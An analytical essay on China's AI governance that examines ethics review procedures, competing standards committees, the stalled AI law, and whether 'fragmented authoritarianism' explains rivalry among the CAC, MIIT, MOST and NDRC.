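If a private company wants to build a chatbot for the public, the project leader first applies to the company's AI ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application describes how the algorithm works, where the data come from, who will use the product and how the company will handle ethical risks. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, as under the 2023 measures. The project leader can appeal within three working days.

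A public chatbot can influence opinion, so it probably belongs on the high-risk list. After the committee's preliminary approval, the company applies to the provincial authority for an expert re-examination, or to the relevant ministry if the central government owns the company. The re-examination can take another 30 days, so the two stages could last about 60 days, not counting the paperwork. Before launch, the company also needs a security assessment based on TC260's criteria and must file with the CAC.

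Article 26 may remove the re-examination where the state already requires registration, filing or approval for deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, and where that procedure covers ethics. The first ethics review is still required. An explanation by MIIT's science and technology department (2026) presents the article as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden.

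Whether the CAC's filing qualifies depends partly on how to read a list comma in the Chinese wording of MIIT's explanation, where it could mean "and" or "or". In Geopolitechs' translation, ethics must be a condition for approval "or" part of what the regulator supervises, while CSET's translation of the draft has "and". The difference matters because the CAC's filing is formally a registration, not an approval. Under the "or" reading, the filing could qualify because the CAC's recommendation algorithm rules already require companies to have an ethics review system. MIIT's stated aim of reducing burdens favours this reading, and MIIT has the power to interpret the article.

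Even then, the other duties attached to the high-risk list would apply. Read literally, the measures require the company to register the project on MOST's platform and have its committee review the project about every six months. The company would follow MIIT's procedure while also reporting to MOST and filing with the CAC.

The measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, though Geopolitechs writes that companies must. Officials may still ask for the proof in practice. If they do, the CAC's filing process would become a check on whether companies had followed MIIT's rule.

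### The standards committees

Article 4 of the ethics measures calls for technical standards on AI ethics but does not say which committee should write them. SESEC expects these standards to start "springing up like mushrooms". Three committees have a claim to the work:

| Committee | Parent body | Secretariat | Main AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | SAC, with the CAC directing its work | China Electronics Standardization Institute, under MIIT | National standards on cybersecurity, data security and AI safety; its working group WG9 handles AI safety |
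| SC42 | TC28, the national information technology committee under SAC | China Electronics Standardization Institute, under MIIT | National standards on general AI technology, including terms, models and testing |
| MIIT/TC1 | MIIT | CAICT, under MIIT | Sector standards on subjects such as evaluation, datasets, large models and AI risk |

MIIT institutes run all three secretariats. A secretariat organises meetings and manages drafts, so the CAC depends on an MIIT institute to run TC260, the committee behind its own AI rules. The CAC's filing system still gives it the stronger claim on TC260's output.

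MIIT/TC1, announced in December 2024, gave MIIT a committee that answers to the ministry alone. Its work on large models and AI risk could overlap with that of both national committees. Formally, MIIT/TC1 writes sector standards and the other two write national ones, but a developer of a general-purpose model could have to meet standards from all three, because the same model may need a security assessment, a general technical test and an industry evaluation.

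The national guidelines on AI standards show a change of leadership from SAC to MIIT. SAC led the first guidelines in 2020, followed by the CAC's Party office, the NDRC, MOST and MIIT. The law firm HSF Kramer lists the issuers of the June 2024 guidelines as MIIT, the CAC's Party office, the NDRC and SAC, without MOST.

The title of the 2020 guidelines referred to "new generation" AI, the phrase used in the research plan that MOST probably wrote in 2017, while the 2024 title referred to the AI industry, which is MIIT's responsibility. The change therefore looks like a handover as AI moved from research into business, though MOST still lost its formal part in planning the standards. The CAC kept second place. In May 2024, a month before MIIT's guidelines, it also led a wider action plan on information technology standards with the market regulator and MIIT.

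### Safety frameworks and tests

Both sides also worked on AI safety. In September 2024 TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that separates risks in the technology itself, such as flawed training data, from risks in its use, such as cyberattacks, and suggests ways to address them. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and gave more attention to people losing control of advanced systems. TC260 also released a standards document on responding to AI emergencies that month, according to AI Safety in China. These documents covered a much wider range of risks than the committee's first test for chatbots, which had focused mainly on political content.

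The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under MIIT, began work on a safety benchmark for generative AI in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the institute was recruiting companies and experts to build it. The benchmark would combine automated attacks on models with human oversight and measure, among other things, false answers, data leaks and resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The institute said existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs.

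The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services also list 31 risks in five categories, from content that violates "core socialist values" to unreliable answers in specialist fields. Chen does not connect the two lists, but the match makes it likely that the institute borrowed TC260's. If so, MIIT's institute is building a tool to measure risks that the CAC's committee defined. The two tests could still compete if companies had to pay for both, or if regulators accepted only one.

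Several Chinese bodies also reportedly competed to serve as the country's AI safety institute. Britain and the United States had announced government institutes to study advanced AI in late 2023, and foreign officials wanted a Chinese counterpart to talk to. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was introduced in February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing research institutions, so no ministry won sole ownership. This structure is consistent with a compromise between rivals, but a network was also an inexpensive way to use the experts China already had. The agencies never published competing bids, which makes the contest hard to verify.

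### The planned AI law

An AI law could settle many of these overlaps by naming a lead regulator. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards such a law, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) recounts. That August, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The model law proposed a national AI office to oversee the field and a "negative list" of products that would need a permit.

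Scholars have proposed a national office, and the government has not adopted the idea. The office would give companies one main regulator, but it would take work from the CAC, MIIT and MOST or add another body above them. A second group of scholars published a draft in March 2024. Its contributors included Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT, according to CSET (2024). CAICT is affiliated with MIIT, but Cheng's involvement does not show that the ministry backed the draft. In 2026 scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. Such a law would be easier to pass, but it could leave the agencies to argue over the division of powers afterwards.

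By late 2025 the government seemed in no hurry to pass a comprehensive AI law. In October the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) described the comprehensive law as stalled and reported a shift towards more flexible rules for particular sectors. The new article commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethics and risk supervision, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. In December the internet authorities were considering a temporary AI rulebook while the law remained on hold, according to MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025). Such a rulebook would probably have strengthened the CAC's position before any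 law divided powers among the agencies.

Official interest revived in 2026. The NDRC's annual report to the legislature called for progress on AI legislation, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. On 11 May the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development". But its legislative work plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, mentions the AI law only in the preface and names no agency to draft it. The plan does name a drafting agency for each of the 14 bills it intends to send to the legislature, such as the Ministry of Public Security for changes to the road traffic law.

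The legislature's 2026 plan puts AI in its lowest category of bills, those still in preparation. It calls for "relevant parties" to research and draft AI legislation and sets no date for any review.

The *Legal Daily* (2026), a state newspaper, interviewed two scholars about an AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended China's practice of regulating specific problems first. He thought a comprehensive law should wait until lawmakers understood the technology, its uses in industry and the existing rules well enough. He also suggested moving algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, which would give the CAC's main tools a stronger legal basis, whichever agency wrote the bill. Dai Xin of Peking University wanted the law to state clearly who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

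Two agencies have spoken publicly about moving the law forward. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reports that in May the vice justice minister, Wu Zeng, said the ministry would speed up AI legislation. The justice ministry is the State Council's legal arm, so it would normally handle a government bill even if another agency had written the first draft. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman also promised faster progress on the law, according to the technology news site TMTPost (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, said China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. According to Caixin (2026), Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system.

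The NDRC's repeated statements and its reported role in coordinating AI policy make it a plausible drafter. But the government has not publicly named it, the justice ministry or any other agency as the drafter, and no official draft has appeared. Three days after Wang spoke, the legislature's standing committee ended a session without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws it adopted, whose subjects include corruption and Antarctica. The committee also approved China's agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization and removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology.

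## How well "fragmented authoritarianism" explains the record

A law or an order from the Party leadership could end the overlaps among the CAC, MIIT and MOST, but neither has come. Fragmented authoritarianism is one explanation for why such overlaps last. Scholars built the theory mostly from research on economic agencies, and it fits some of the bodies that govern AI better than others.

### The theory and its limits

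Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the theory of fragmented authoritarianism in *Policy Making in China* (1988). Lieberthal restated it in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), a collection by scholars who had interviewed Chinese officials. He argued that authority below the very top of the system is "fragmented and disjointed".

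The argument starts from the equal rank of ministries and provinces, none of which can give another an order. If a project needs several of them, each can block it, so they have to bargain. Lieberthal defines bargaining as negotiation over resources between units that can in effect veto each other. If they fail to agree, the dispute goes up to leaders who outrank them all. According to Lampton, those leaders may not settle it either, because they may know too little, not care, lack the means to enforce a decision or disagree among themselves.

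Lampton's example is the Gezhouba Dam on the Yangtze. The Ministry of Communications, which was responsible for inland shipping, wanted more lock capacity. The lead agency, the Ministry of Water Conservancy and Electric Power, had to pay for the whole project, so the Ministry of Communications could ask for a great deal at no cost to itself. The two ministries argued repeatedly over how much to spend on locks. Joint AI rules involve much less money but work a little like this, because a co-signer can ask for a clause that the lead agency would not have written.

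Lieberthal acknowledged that researchers had studied mainly the economic agencies, where foreigners had the best access, and that none had regular access to officials of ministerial rank or above. Contributors who studied other fields found less bargaining. In education, the centre set vague standards and lower levels gradually worked out how to meet them. In the personnel system, officials carried out clear policies and ignored vague ones. The theory also did not fit the "leading groups" through which top leaders manage clusters of agencies, because personal relationships mattered most there. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining is more likely when tangible resources are at stake, both sides need each other and the rules are unclear.

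These limits matter for AI because the theory has the least support for the CAC, which has written most of China's binding AI rules. The CAC has roots in propaganda and ties to a former leading group, whereas MIIT and the NDRC are economic agencies, much closer to the ones the theory was built on.

*Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) kept the idea of bargaining but included more participants. Mertha argued that journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials only marginally connected to an issue had become "policy entrepreneurs", who use divisions within the state to promote their ideas. His cases include a dispute over the Yangliuhu hydropower project, which affected the 2,000-year-old Dujiangyan irrigation works. Opponents presented the issue as one of cultural heritage rather than economic development, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a legitimate reason to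 join the dispute.

Mertha's version helps explain how a magazine article on delivery riders could lead to a clause in the CAC's algorithm rules, or how scholars could soften the draft rules on generative AI. But policy entrepreneurs in his account succeed by exploiting divisions between competing agencies. In the AI cases, the CAC may simply have responded to public anger and expert advice.

### Where writers on AI have used it

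Much of the literature on Chinese AI is about a different kind of fragmentation, between Beijing and local governments. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the 2017 national plan promoted existing local initiatives, contrary to the common view that it was a command from the top. By his count, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016. He adds that some provinces relabelled their old plans after the national plan to attract central support. The dates show that the provinces did not wait for Beijing, though they do not prove that Beijing copied them. They also have no bearing on whether the CAC and MIIT compete.

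In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu also considers technology companies, and argues that in both China and the United States they increasingly act as regulators alongside central and local governments and that they exploit differences between jurisdictions. This work too is about relations between the centre, the localities and industry, and ministries play only a minor part in it.

Writers who describe China's AI governance as fragmented authoritarianism often cite Huw Roberts and his co-authors. *State, Society, and Market* (Chen and Xu) cites *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2023) for a model that balances central agencies against local governments while strengthening central control. The cited article's abstract does not use the term "fragmented authoritarianism". It describes a Chinese strategy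 focused on innovation and, more recently, on "common prosperity", the leadership's campaign against inequality. Even in Chen and Xu's account, the model concerns relations between Beijing and local governments, so it is poor evidence of rivalry between ministries.

Chen and Xu themselves prefer to describe a network in which the state, companies and society produce rules together, based on case studies of content regulation and of systems to stop children becoming addicted to games and apps. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) deals more directly with ministries, listing overlapping mandates among the cyberspace, industry and market regulators as a challenge. But overlapping mandates are only a condition for bargaining, and agencies can have them without conflict.

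The two kinds of fragmentation can change independently. The central government could tighten its control over the provinces while its ministries compete over who exercises that control.

### Rival explanations

In *China's AI Development Trajectory*, Bartley (2025) argues that the leadership has taken more control since it began to treat AI as a matter of national security. Local competition worked well enough while China could buy foreign technology, but American export controls exposed its weaknesses. China had aimed to make 70 percent of its own semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30 percent. Bartley sees a shift towards central coordination from 2022, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries. Bartley still describes the system as a hybrid, with central control over strategic technologies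 and more local freedom elsewhere.

His evidence is better on the provinces than on the ministries. He cites two documents for closer coordination, one issued by MIIT in 2021 and the other by MOST and five other ministries in 2022. They show ministries directing the localities, but not how those ministries settled matters among themselves.

Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, tested the centralisation argument on another technology policy, the effort to join military and civilian industry. The Party set up a commission for it in January 2017, chaired by Xi, but the NDRC, the military and the body that supervises state companies still seemed to want different things. Lim found the evidence inconclusive and proposed keeping the theory but building the Party hierarchy into it. MOST's failure to gain regulatory power from its new Party status supports Lim's caution.

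Singer and Sheehan explain the changes by a cycle of control and growth. When leaders think that China is behind in technology, they loosen the rules and promote the industry, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. Different agencies gain at different points:

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Leading agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | MOST |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, with economic growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | CAC |
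| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | CAC and NDRC |
| From early 2025 | Strong again after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but with a weak economy | Not yet clear |

This account allows for rivalry. Singer and Sheehan also describe a "fiercely competitive inter-bureaucratic environment" in which the CAC took the lead. The leadership's mood determines what kind of policy it wants, and the agencies compete to supply it. The account is weakest for the latest period, when confidence and the economy push policy in opposite directions, so one or the other could explain almost any transfer of power after early 2025.

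Sheehan has also proposed a "policy funnel" to describe how an idea becomes a rule. Social problems, Party ideology and foreign debates feed into the funnel, scholars and companies argue over the idea, and then the agencies write it into a regulation. The funnel is useful for tracing where a clause came from, but less so for predicting which agency will prevail. Sheehan's own forecast in 2023 that MOST might rise turned out wrong for domestic regulation.

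Fewer people explicitly argue that the division of labour is planned, but Sheehan comes close in his 2026 guide to Chinese AI policy. He calls the CAC the regulator, the NDRC the coordinator and MIIT "tech support", and says MOST handles the big scientific picture. He says the Party bodies and the State Council provide direction and approval but usually leave the detailed requirements to the agencies below them. He also describes turf wars, but agencies can have clear main jobs and still fight over the work that falls between them.

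### What each account predicts

None of these authors set out predictions about signatures or waiver clauses. The table infers them from the general arguments.

| Evidence | Bargaining among agencies | Planned division of labour | Direction from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Agencies sign in return for clauses, so lists and texts change between draft and final version | The subject of a rule determines who signs it | Lists change across many rules after a leadership decision |
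| Duplicated procedures | Common, because no agency can abolish another's | Few, or each at a different stage | They survive only while the leadership tolerates them |
| Waiver clauses | Vague, so each agency can keep its own procedure | Precise about which approval counts | They follow an instruction to reduce burdens on companies |
| Timing of transfers | After a dispute, with the loser keeping some powers | When the work itself changes | Soon after a reorganisation or a change in priorities |

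The theory that policy cycles between control and growth is a version of the top-down explanation, but it predicts more specifically that power will move to the CAC when leaders feel confident and to the development agencies when they feel China is behind.

The evidence from duplicated procedures is mixed, since a chatbot's ethics review and its CAC filing overlap but come at different stages. The waiver in Article 26 of the AI ethics measures is slight evidence of bargaining. A planner who wanted to spare companies the second ethics review could have waived it for every service that files with the CAC, but the drafters made the waiver depend on an ambiguous condition. Careless drafting would produce the same result, and MIIT's stated aim of reducing burdens would also be expected if the policy were directed from the top.

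### The rise of the NDRC

The NDRC's reported coordinating role is most consistent with direction from the top. It came just when the cycle would predict a shift towards growth, and there is no sign that the NDRC got the role by bargaining with the CAC.

Fragmented authoritarianism can still explain why the leadership would want a coordinator, since agencies of similar rank have trouble coordinating themselves. It also suggests that the NDRC, which Sheehan places only slightly above the ministries it is supposed to coordinate, would have to bargain with them whenever the leaders did not back it.

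The NDRC does have ties to powerful leaders. He Lifeng, now a vice premier, was a senior official there from 2014 to 2022 and ran it for part of that time, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, oversees it for the State Council. Sheehan admits that he does not know how much these ties matter. If they helped the NDRC, the explanation would be the personal politics among top leaders that Lieberthal thought his theory could not capture.

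The NDRC was also involved in AI policy earlier than its absence from the CAC's first rules suggests. Zeng mentions a three-year AI plan that the NDRC issued in May 2016 with MOST, MIIT and the Party group whose office was the CAC. As an economic planner, the NDRC signed plans to promote AI, stayed out of rules on news feeds and deepfakes, and returned when regulation threatened growth, much as a division of labour would predict.

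### The move of AI ethics to MIIT

The choice of MIIT to lead on AI ethics looks most like a division of labour, since AI had moved from laboratories into products. The leadership may have prepared for the change with the March 2023 reorganisation, which narrowed MOST's role. But MIIT published its draft 29 months later, a long time if the leadership had already ordered the transfer.

The resulting split of powers is easier to explain by bargaining. MOST kept, among other things, the registration platform and a say over the high-risk list, which a ministry losing control of a subject would try to hold on to. But reusing a working platform is cheaper than building another, so a planner might have chosen the same split.

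Medicine and the life sciences, the other fields that the 2022 ethics guidelines singled out, would make a good comparison. If the health authorities take over review there on similar terms, the transfer of AI review to MIIT will look like routine delegation. If MOST keeps that role, the transfer must have had a cause particular to AI or to MIIT.

### The contest over CnAISDA

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is the strongest example of bargaining. The United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in November 2024. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese specialists concerned about safety then pressed the government to create one, acting somewhat like Mertha's policy entrepreneurs. The bureaucracy debated the idea through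 late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that different parts of it competed for ownership.

The resulting network, whose members include MIIT's CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, debuted three months after the meeting. If agencies could block each other, one would expect a missed deadline and a body without a single strong owner. China may also have doubted that an institute would get it invited, and so had little reason to hurry.

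Sheehan and others were also told that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC. If that is right, the agency that the leadership had reportedly chosen to coordinate AI policy did gain an advantage over the others. Bargaining would then explain CnAISDA's loose structure, while direction from the leadership would explain why the NDRC oversees it.

### Signatures and interviews as evidence

The evidence for all of this is thin. The order in which agencies are listed is a poor guide to their influence, both in joint rules and elsewhere. According to Sheehan's guide, the Chinese readout of the 2024 talks with the United States on AI listed MOST ahead of the NDRC and the CAC, with a Party foreign affairs commission last. Yet MOST's role in domestic regulation had shrunk by then. The order may reflect the subjects of the talks or the seniority of those attending.

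Interviews reveal more, but they come from an unrepresentative group. Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials and experts best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often have little experience of such contact or little wish for it. Staff at a think tank such as CAICT may therefore shape outsiders' picture of a dispute more than officials at the CAC do. People in weaker organisations also have reason to notice rivalry, because they are more likely to lose by it. Sheehan warns that outside accounts of turf wars are partly speculation, and this applies to the CnAISDA story too, because he does not name his sources for it. The same guide also makes a small error, dating the final AI ethics rule to 2025, although MIIT had published only a draft by then.

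Lieberthal, who helped build the theory, noted that Chinese interviewees, in good faith, tended to remember earlier periods in line with the official view of the day. Hindsight could also colour accounts of the 2023 dispute over generative AI, because anyone describing it today already knows that the NDRC rose and that MOST faded from regulation. Bargaining over money and projects also became central to the theory partly because researchers could see it easily. Ministries' written comments on each other's AI drafts would be much better evidence, but the government does not publish them.
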